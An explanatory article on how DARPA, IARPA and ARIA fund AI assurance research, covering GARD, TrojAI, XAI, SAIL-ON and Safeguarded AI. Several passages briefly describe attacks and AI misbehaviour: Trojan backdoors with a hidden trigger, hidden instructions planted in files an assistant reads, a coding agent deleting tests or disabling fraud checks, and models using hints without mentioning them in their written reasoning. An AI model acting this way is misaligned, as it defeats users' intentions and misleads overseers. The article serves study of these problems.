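# DARPA, IARPA and ARIA as funders of AI assurance research

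## What is an ARPA-style agency, and what does it mean to assure an AI system?

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder that hires programme managers for limited terms and lets each build, steer and stop a portfolio of projects aimed at one technical goal. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the United States government set up in 1958 and later renamed DARPA (the D stands for Defense). Two younger agencies adopted its way of working: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the American intelligence agencies, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which serves the British public. All three have funded research on AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably under stated conditions.

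### The agencies and whom they serve

The United States created DARPA to avoid another shock like the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The agency's stated mission is still to "create and prevent technological surprise" for national security. It is part of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, and serves the armed forces, but much of its work has found civilian uses. The ARPANET, from which the internet grew, goes back to a single programme manager of the 1960s, J. C. R. Licklider, as DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) recounts. Stephen Winchell, the director since May 2025, was earlier chief engineer of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI team that worked on what it called algorithmic warfare.

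IARPA began work in 2007, during the reorganisation of American intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By its own account, the intelligence agencies wanted the advantage that DARPA had long given the Pentagon. IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies. It funds research for all of them but does not deploy technology itself. Russell Miller became its director in December 2025, according to IARPA's *Leadership* page.

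ARIA has a less orthodox origin. Dominic Cummings argued for a British DARPA before he entered government, then won over the prime minister, Boris Johnson, while serving as his chief adviser. PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* describes the result as perhaps the first government agency "dreamed up in a blog post". Parliament passed the founding Act in 2022, and the agency opened in January 2023, sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) refers to breakthroughs "that benefit everyone", and the agency's mission mentions no military or intelligence customer. Its managers therefore have a far wider choice of problems than their American counterparts.

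Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive of Britain's ARIA in February 2026, previously worked at America's DARPA. From May 2022 she ran its Information Innovation Office, which is responsible for much of the agency's AI and cybersecurity research, as DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher* records. She was leading a cybersecurity initiative at the research organisation RAND when ARIA chose her, according to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups. During an earlier period at DARPA, from 2011 to 2014, she created a programme on provably secure software for military vehicles. ARIA's main AI assurance programme is now based on the same family of techniques.

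When ARIA announced Fisher's appointment, Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that it would raise questions about a drift towards defence research. By September 2026 the public argument had shifted to keeping science firms in Britain, and Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported Fisher's response to pressure from the House of Lords on the issue. Since May 2026 her former office at DARPA has again been called the Information Processing Techniques Office, under Patrick Lincoln (DARPA, 2026), so older and newer documents use different names for it.

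### A programme from start to finish

An ARPA-style agency starts a programme by hiring a scientist or engineer to run it, often from a university or a company, for a term of a few years. All IARPA programme managers serve such terms, and the agency says it has had more than 100 of them since 2007. ARIA calls them Programme Directors and recruits them in cohorts, the second of which arrived in April 2025. Turnover brings in new ideas, but it also means that a programme can continue after the person who thought of it has left. Hava Siegelmann was the manager when DARPA opened Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its programme on deceptive attacks against AI, in 2019, and Bruce Draper was running it a few years later.

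The new manager then has to persuade the agency that a problem deserves its money. DARPA's standard test is a list of questions that George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, put to anyone with a proposal. In paraphrase:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
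- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- What will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams?

The question about exams probably shapes a programme the most, because to answer it, the manager must say in advance what would count as failure. ARIA asks for a written "programme thesis" and applies its own test: the capability should change people's view of what is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to come about unless ARIA steps in.

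Once the agency approves the idea, the manager publishes it. In the United States this is usually done through a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public document that describes the research problem and invites proposals. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) is a good example and covers most of Heilmeier's questions. DARPA judged that current practice fell short because each defence stopped a particular attack, and researchers soon devised another that got round it. The new approach was to develop a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable, along with defences that would work against whole classes of attack. DARPA explicitly refused to fund work on defences against single attacks.

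The announcement also splits the problem into numbered technical areas (TAs), each with its own objective and teams. In GARD, DARPA expected to fund several teams for TA1, which covered theory and defence algorithms, but only one for TA2, which covered the evaluation framework. Reviewers assess the proposals against published criteria, and the agency signs agreements with the winners, whom DARPA and IARPA call performers and ARIA calls Creators. The legal form of the agreement strongly affects how soon work can start. The agency does none of the research itself. Draper made this point in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode, where he said that GARD had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the work.

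Performers in DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI programmes do not evaluate their own work. DARPA barred any organisation chosen for GARD's TA1 from joining TA2, so that no team could build both a defence and the test of that defence. IARPA kept a similar separation in TrojAI, which studied hidden behaviour planted in AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four test-and-evaluation partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and Sandia National Laboratory, separately from the four lead performers. The performers built software to detect tampered models and competed on a public leaderboard. After each round, the test-and-evaluation team determined which methods had succeeded and under what conditions.

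The work runs in phases, and the tests get harder with each one. GARD's plan allowed 48 months, divided into one phase of 12 months and two of 18. Teams were to start with ordinary colour photographs and move on to images that include depth or infrared, while those that chose audio were to progress from classifying sounds to transcribing speech from a limited vocabulary. The end of a phase is the natural time for a manager to keep, redirect or drop a team. According to a 2013 copy of IARPA's *Organization* page, programmes typically last three to five years and none becomes permanent. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, writes in the annual report that Programme Directors need the freedom to scale up successes quickly and to stop projects and move the money. These are the agencies' own accounts, and evidence of how often managers use that freedom is harder to find.

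The last stage is transition, the handover of results to an organisation that will use and maintain them. IARPA's recipients are intelligence agencies. GARD's could in principle be anyone, because its teams released their tools as open-source software, with one toolkit for developers of AI systems and another for the people who test them. Opinions differ on how far an ARPA-style agency takes its inventions. *The DARPA Model*, a volume of studies of the agency, describes DARPA as rejecting the hand-offs usual at other innovation agencies and nurturing a technology towards a finished product. According to DARPA itself, its programmes establish that something can work, and transition partners then take the lead on implementation and commercialisation. The difference matters a good deal for assurance tools because they become outdated. Draper did not believe any defence would be perfect forever.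 He hoped a community would keep writing new defences as new attacks appeared, and that community has to outlast the programme that started it.

Most academic research is funded differently. A scientist picks the question, a panel of peers ranks the proposals, and the winner works with little interference and reports mainly in publications. This protects research that no official would have thought to commission, but a panel's need for agreement can count against unusual ideas, and nobody is responsible for combining the separate grants into one working result. Foundation staff have more freedom than either a panel or a programme manager. They can back an organisation because they trust the people in it, sometimes after a few conversations, and they can pay its general running costs instead of funding a defined piece of research. They rarely make grantees compete on a common test or hire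 an independent team to score them. They answer to a donor, whereas a programme manager answers to a public agency and, at DARPA and IARPA, plans for a government customer from the start.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance is the broadest of the terms in use. A hospital seeking assurance about a diagnostic model might ask for evidence that it misses fewer than two tumours in a hundred on scans from the hospital's own machines. That evidence holds only for the stated conditions, so the hospital needs new evidence if it buys a new scanner.

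Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has manipulated them. A car's camera system is robust to weather if it reads a stop sign in snow about as reliably as in sunshine.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a street sign with a few stickers that make a car's software misread it. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the right answer. The attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some limit *ε*, for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, and the defender wants a model for which no such *δ* exists. Whether a change falls within the limit depends on how one measures its size. Faint noise spread over every pixel of a photograph is small by one measure, and a sticker that changes a few pixels completely is small by another. A defence against the noise may not work against the sticker,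 which was among DARPA's complaints about the best methods available in 2019.

A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In IARPA's example, a model classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing, and an attacker has trained it to label anyone with a military patch a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would notice the errors. An attacker plants a Trojan before the model reaches its users, usually through the training data, whereas an adversarial example is an input given to the model once it is in use. Developers often adapt downloaded models, and a Trojan may survive the adaptation.

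An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, with no outside attacker involved. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests instead.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, with a machine checking the proof. Engineers might prove that a drone's flight software never reads memory outside its allotted region, whatever messages it receives. Unlike testing, which samples some of the possible cases, a proof covers every case within the specification, but it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme she directs, Nora Ammann acknowledges that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have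 to audit carefully.

### Three aims that people confuse

Phrases such as "AI security" and "safe AI" can refer to quite different projects. Suppose a bank uses an AI coding assistant. Criminals may try to corrupt the assistant, for instance by hiding instructions in a file it will read, and the bank will want to protect its AI from them. The bank may also use the assistant to find and repair flaws in its old payment software, in which case the AI is protecting another system. Or an engineer may ask the assistant to make the payment software faster, and it may do so by switching off the fraud checks. This last case involves no attacker, and the bank's problem is to keep its AI from acting against its users' intentions.

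GARD and TrojAI aimed to protect AI from attackers. Draper worried that an adversary could cause crashes among a city's self-driving cars, which led him to count civilian systems as part of DARPA's business. The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition, used AI to protect other systems by finding and patching weaknesses in ordinary software. ARIA's Safeguarded AI initially aimed to control AI itself. Its original thesis, from early 2024, proposed that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" with mathematical guarantees of safety. The 2026 version is closer to using AI to protect other systems, with AI agents producing formally verified software and hardware and an initial focus on cybersecurity.

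Three DARPA programmes, Explainable AI, SAIL-ON and Competency-Aware Machine Learning, dealt with ordinary failure, in which a person relies on a system in a situation it cannot handle. Such failure involves no attacker and no unintended aim on the system's part, so these programmes do not fit neatly under any of the aims above.

A model can meet one aim and fail another. For example, a model free of Trojans can still delete the tests, and one that repairs software very well may be easy to fool.

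The table lists the programmes roughly in order of their calls for proposals. IARPA's general history dates TrojAI to 2015, but the agency did not invite proposals until May 2019.

| Programme | Agency | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Build models whose decisions users can understand and judge |
| Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty (SAIL-ON) | DARPA | Call in 2019 | Build systems that detect and adapt to unexpected changes in their surroundings |
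| Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) | DARPA | Call in 2019 | Build systems that can estimate and report how well they will do a task |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | Call in February 2019, for four years | Develop general defences against manipulated inputs and training data |
| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | IARPA | Call in May 2019 | Detect hidden behaviour in finished models before anyone deploys them |
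| AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Use AI to find and patch flaws in widely used software |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 (planned) | Originally, place AI behind mathematical safety guarantees; now, use AI to produce formally verified systems |

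## What did DARPA learn about explaining AI decisions?

DARPA began its Explainable AI (XAI) programme because the most accurate machine-learning systems were often the hardest to understand. Early AI programs followed explicit rules and could print the steps of their reasoning. A neural network forms its own internal representation of the data, and nobody can tell from its millions of numerical settings why it labelled a photograph as it did. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for investigation. Such software often raises false alarms, so the analyst needs grounds for deciding whether to follow up a recommendation. The call also described an operator who tests an autonomous system and has to decide how to use it in future missions. These users would know their own field but not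 machine learning, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016).

DARPA wanted such people to "appropriately trust" AI, which means accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. Even a clear explanation does harm if it leads an analyst to accept a false alarm. The agency therefore planned from the start to test explanations on people.

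### How DARPA organised the work

David Gunning, the programme manager, published the announcement in August 2016. Research ran from May 2017 to 2021, and Matt Turek took over from Gunning in 2019. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 teams in TA1, most of them led by universities. Each had to build a more understandable model and an interface that presented explanations to users, because DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from the right combination of the two. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation in TA2. It began with a long survey of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). The Naval Research Laboratory was the test-and-evaluation team.

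Two parts of DARPA's plan changed. DARPA had intended to spend the last 30 months testing the teams on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range of problems. The evaluators therefore scored the design of each team's user studies instead, including the choice of task, the participants and the analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but it left no common measure for comparing the 11 approaches. DARPA had also asked the psychology team for a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. That proved too ambitious, and the team produced a descriptive model.

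DARPA had assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. By 2021 the programme had some evidence that training a system to explain its decisions could improve its performance, because the explanations gave it extra information to learn from. Nobody had established how often this would happen.

### How the explanations worked

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a way to make such a map for any image classifier without looking inside it. They worked at Boston University, which belonged to a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. Their software generates many random masks, each a coarse grid of dark and clear squares with softened edges. It lays each mask over the photograph, runs the classifier on what remains visible, and records the classifier's confidence in a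 label such as "cow". A pixel's importance is roughly the average confidence over the masks that left it visible:

*S*(*p*) ≈ (1 / *Nq*) × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ(*p*)

Here *I* is the image, *M*ᵢ is one of *N* masks (1 where clear, 0 where dark), ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, *f* is the classifier's confidence, and *q* is the average value of a mask at a pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of several sheep in which a well-known classifier had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggested that the training data might have contained few black sheep, but they could not confirm this from the map. It shows which region influenced the classifier, but not whether the classifier responded to colour, shape or something else there.

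Oregon State University worked on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Such an agent estimates the future score *Q*(*s*, *a*) that it will earn by taking action *a* in situation *s*, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent to make a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

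*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*), summed over the reward types *c*

The interface drew each estimate as a bar, so a user could compare two actions and see, for instance, that the agent had chosen to do less damage to the enemy to protect its own side. The agent makes its choice by adding up the same numbers, so the bars involve no approximation, but they don't show how the neural network arrived at each number.

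A team led by the company Charles River Analytics looked for the causes of an agent's decisions. It changed one feature of a situation at a time, recorded how the agent's action changed, and built a separate causal model in terms that a player would use, such as the number of enemies nearby. This produced counterfactual explanations, such as that the agent turned west because an enemy was ahead and would otherwise have gone straight on. However, many different changes could have altered a decision, and researchers have no agreed way of choosing which to mention. For example, when flowers die for lack of water, people blame the gardener, even though the flowers would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them.

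The same team found that some agents follow no general rule that could explain their decisions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played the Atari game Amidar well and appeared to dodge its enemies cleverly. The team's software could not produce a sensible explanation of the agent's moves. The researchers suspected a fault in the software, then tried removing enemies and marking parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. The failed explanation was useful because ordinary play had not revealed this weakness.

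### When explanations helped people

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them unsupervised, through paid online task services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The smaller experiments were more revealing. In one, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The students followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, they predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did. One group received no explanation, one received saliency maps, one received reward bars, and one received both. At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

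Students who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who saw a given kind with everyone who did not, the benefit was significant for reward bars but only marginal for saliency maps (*p* = 0.086). The two had different strengths. Only eight students noticed that the agent was irrationally averse to penalties for harming its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps.

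The students' predictions were much less encouraging. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (2021) that accuracy varied greatly between decisions in every group, with no evidence that it improved during the session. The students could describe the agent better but could not reliably predict its next move, which DARPA's test operator would need to do. The scoring may be part of the problem, because marking predictions only as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a wild guess. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues later argued that traditional measures of prediction can mislead, and tried an alternative called "Loss in Value" with 69 participants.

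Charles River's final study found an improvement in joint performance. Participants with moderate experience of the video game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of marines. After studying the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher with it. Some moved their own units to lure enemies away from the places where the AI would fail. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, though they leave the full findings to another publication. The study is good evidence that explanations can help a human and an AI work together, but the planted faults followed short rules. Faults that arise naturally may be much harder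 to put into words. The team's first attempt, with a more complicated game, had limited success because users could not absorb so much information in an hour.

A saliency map can also expose a bad strategy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched an agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen. From the video alone, 67.7% thought it was mainly following the ball. After seeing the maps, the same proportion said it was attending to the hints.

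Oregon State then found that people did better when they had a procedure for using explanations. It adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion that dates from the 1970s. Participants predicted what should happen next, watched what did happen, explained it, and wrote down what they had learned. They reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had only the explanations. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct. Since both groups had the same explanations, the procedure must account for the difference. An agency could adopt such a review without inventing a new kind of explanation.

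### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

A user may find an explanation clear and satisfying but perform no better with it. Gunning and Aha therefore list satisfaction separately from the user's understanding of the system, ability to judge when to trust it, and success at the task. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study in which people matched conference papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident, and most believed the highlights helped, but neither result is evidence that they chose better reviewers.

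By contrast, some StarCraft players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail in that way. Others watched the AI fail a few times, called it terrible and were reluctant to use it again. A developer who selected explanations by user ratings might have discarded accurate ones.

Explanations can still help users. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports three studies of people who used AI to help identify mushrooms, a task where mistakes can be dangerous. Visual explanations led to better-founded trust and more correct decisions. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and what the user has to decide.

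### Does the explanation reflect the computation?

An explanation that people find useful may still misdescribe the model. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. Researchers who grade a saliency map by how well it matches a hand-drawn box around the car will penalise the map for correctly marking the road.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested the map on the classifier itself. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in order of the importance the map assigned them and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. A steep fall suggested that the map had correctly identified the pixels that mattered. The insertion test added pixels in the same order and measured how fast confidence rose. They acknowledged that, in both tests, altering a picture can introduce misleading evidence. If the pixels added to a blank background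 happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may label the picture a balloon.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues raised the more basic doubt that a saliency map might not depend on the model it is meant to explain. Software that only traces outlines can produce a convincing picture of a dog without using the classifier. To detect this, they replaced a trained model's settings with random ones and made the map again. In a model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure sensitivity to each input, so an explanation that reports those weights must change when they do. If a map hardly changes after the model has lost everything it learned, it cannot help anyone find errors in what the model learned. They also trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its maps with the original ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution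 in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were largely independent of both the model and the labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object in these pictures and passed a modified test, as did a simpler method. The original failure therefore may not mean that the method fails in every setting. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong, and nobody knows what the correct map would be for ordinary photographs.

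### After the programme

DARPA collected the teams' code, papers and reports in a public XAI Toolkit. Researchers in the programme also built a tool for visualising poisoned training data and applied that work to a dataset from IARPA's TrojAI. In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) presented the programme on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, a likely user of such tools, but the page is not evidence that testers adopted them.

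Researchers still use these methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a neutral comparison. If a method designed for a particular kind of network does no better than RISE, access to the network's internals gave it no advantage. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a new image classifier. Evaluating explanations with people remains contentious. In a talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow returned to DARPA's 2016 goals to ask why so many studies measure explanations wrongly.

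Much current research tries to identify the internal features that produce large language models' answers. In XAI, a Raytheon BBN team did an early version of this by matching individual neurons to concepts such as "wheels" and "handlebars" so that a system could explain why it had recognised a bicycle. These labels can be as misleading as saliency maps, so researchers alter a feature and check whether the answer changes as it should if the label is correct.

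Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easier to read than a heat map, but it is also a model output and may omit what determined the answer. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. In these experiments, models have used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so readers need independent evidence that the reasoning is accurate, even when it is convincing.

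## Can an AI system tell when a task is beyond it?

An explanation helps a person judge a decision that a system has already made, but DARPA's analysts and test operators also need to know beforehand when conditions have changed too much for them to rely on the system's output. Two of the agency's 2019 programmes addressed this problem. Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) focused on systems that forecast their own performance, and Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) focused on worlds that change after training. A later programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), looks for mathematical guarantees of when a system will succeed or fail.

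### What counts as novelty

In SAIL-ON, novelty is a change in the world that a system's training did not cover. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defined it as a situation that violates an assumption, possibly an unwritten one, about agents, their environment or their interactions. For example, a chess program that has only played on boards with eight columns depends on there being eight, whether or not its programmers thought about it.

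*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The agent succeeds when the missiles have the same range as in training. When the range increases, the enemy shoots the jet down, and the agent keeps sending aircraft that are destroyed in the same way. An agent built for an open world would have to detect that something had changed, characterise the change as longer missile range, and adapt by choosing another route. An agent that aborts the mission without losing an aircraft scores half a point, so it gets some credit for recognising that the task has become too dangerous.

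Researchers disagree about whether to define novelty relative to an agent or to its environment. If an agent's model sets a maximum missile range of 50 km, a missile that flies 51 km is new to that agent, but Chadwick and colleagues regard such a small difference as a nuisance. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Two agents with different training can then face the same novelty and be compared fairly. The agent-centred definition is better for assessing how prepared a particular system is.

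A working group within SAIL-ON sorted novelties into eight types. The table shows the final version, with chess examples from *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025).

| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent has a new opening strategy |
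| Actions | The outward behaviour of other actors | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | A piece that captures another also leaves the board |
| Environment | Features independent of any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
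| Goals | What other actors are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Chains of changes that no actor directly chose | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Agents faced new objects in the first phase of the programme and new goals and events only in the last. The phases were ordered by complexity, which does not reliably predict difficulty. For example, a new opening strategy could be harder for a chess program to handle than a wider board if its method of choosing moves did not depend on the board's size.

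### A change at an undisclosed moment

DARPA complained that in earlier research, the people who built a solution also invented the novelty used to test it. SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023 under programme manager Ted Senator, gave the two jobs to different teams. Ten teams designed agents, six designed evaluations, and a firewall kept the agents' designers from learning what the novelties would be. This account comes from Holder and colleagues, who include Senator and other participants in the programme.

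The evaluators mostly used games and simulations. In Angry Birds an agent destroys pigs by firing birds from a slingshot, and in CartPole it keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart. Other agents played Monopoly or worked in versions of Minecraft and the shooting game Doom. The evaluators also set perception tasks, such as recognising images and human activities. By the end, each agent had to cope with all eight types of novelty in three domains and a separate military simulation.

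In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe how a trial works. The agent receives a series of ordinary problems in a fixed order and has one attempt at each. At an undisclosed point, the evaluators change the world, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. After every problem, the agent reports a probability that the world has changed, and the evaluators count a detection when this passes the agent's chosen threshold. After the trial, they reset the agent so that nothing it learned carries over into the next one. As a baseline, a strong conventional agent with no special means of handling novelty attempts the same problems.

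SAIL-ON counted a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reported a change after it had happened and never before. It used this rule because ordinary accuracy scores can mislead. An agent that reports novelty on every problem has detected nothing, yet it scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates before and after the change.

Suppose an agent plays ten trials of a card game (the numbers here are invented). In six trials it detects the change correctly, after delays of 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 games. It raises a false alarm in two others and reports nothing in the remaining two. Its correct-detection rate is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 20%, and its average delay is 36 / 6 = 6 games. The average leaves out the changes the agent missed, so an agent that detected only obvious changes could have a short average delay.

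Two further measures cover adaptation. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it, and performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two after the change:

NRP = *P*(agent, after) / *P*(baseline, before)

PTI = *P*(agent, after) / [*P*(agent, after) + *P*(baseline, after)]

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% afterwards, and the agent wins 45% afterwards. NRP is then 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. PTI is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60, and anything above 0.5 means the agent did better than the baseline. The evaluators also calculated both measures for the first tenth of the problems after the change, which rewards quick recovery.

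Papers from the programme calculate NRP differently, so readers who compare them need to check the formulas. Pinto and colleagues divide by the sum of the two performances, which would change the 0.75 above to 0.43. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* uses the simple ratio but calculates the agent's performance from only the last 100 samples of a test.

### How well the agents did

A team from Arizona State University and Tufts University built one of the more successful Monopoly players, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021). The agent looks only one move ahead. It values each possible position by adding up the worth of its properties, the rent it expects to gain and lose, and the benefit of completing a colour set. The agent can update the rents, prices and dice probabilities used in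 this sum. When an observed value differs from the expected one, it reports a novelty and recalculates.

An independent evaluator ran the trials. In each one, an agent played 100 games against three baseline players, and the evaluator introduced one hidden change. The table compares the agent with the best competing SAIL-ON agent. A player no better than the other three would win about a quarter of its games.

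| Change to Monopoly | Correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New classes of object or action, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New classes of object or action, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attributes such as rent, easy | 90.3% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attributes such as rent, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
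| Positions and colour sets, easy | 52% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Positions and colour sets, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent detected changed attributes best, probably because rents and prices were among the quantities it already tracked. Detection and performance were only loosely connected. On the hard new classes, the agent detected twice as many changes as its best competitor but won far fewer games. On the hard changes to positions and colour sets, it correctly detected fewer than a third of them and still won more often than in ordinary Monopoly.

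Holder and colleagues drew the same lesson from the programme as a whole. Some agents coped without adapting, because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed, and the ability to characterise a novelty did not significantly help an agent adapt to it. These findings are encouraging for robustness but a problem for an operator who wants a warning, because an agent may fail to report a change that ruins its performance. The "easy" and "hard" labels were also unreliable, and Holder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

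Human players performed far better than the 11 agents in a study by the Australian National University team that built SAIL-ON's Angry Birds tests (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). For the study, *NovPhy*, the team combined eight novelties, one of each type, with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, and made sure that no solution could avoid the novelty. Some agents that did well on normal tasks did significantly worse once there was a novelty, and those that could adapt typically took longer than people.

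Gamage and colleagues point out that detecting a change is trivial in this design because the old solution always stops working. The human advantage they found is therefore in adapting to the change. An agent judging whether a task is beyond it may face a harder problem, because its usual method can keep producing plausible results long after conditions have changed.

### Would a real surprise resemble the tests?

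People invented the changes in these trials, so success against them may not predict success against real ones. Molineaux and colleagues note that experts normally construct such scenarios by hand, for a single environment. Chadwick and colleagues excluded trivial novelties and those that would make the jet's mission easier, and they wanted new events to stay "reasonable and realistic". Their own historical example, the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, was messier. NATO met better-equipped troops than it expected, anti-aircraft fire that forced its aircraft to fly higher, and missiles whose operators controlled their radar emissions in unexpected ways. A SAIL-ON trial, by contrast, contained one sudden and lasting change, and Pinto and colleagues assume that the agent has been given this fact beforehand, an advantage no deployed system has.

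The evaluators' main answer is the firewall, which kept an agent's designers from knowing what the change would be, so they could not tune the agent to it. Testing in several domains also made tricks suited to one game less likely to work. In its call, DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to long lists of prepared situations. Molineaux and colleagues took this further with a formal language for describing a world's objects, actions and physical processes. Software can alter such a description to produce an unlimited supply of novelties that no expert has selected. In CartPole, one alteration might change how a push affects the cart, and another might change the range of the pole's starting angles.

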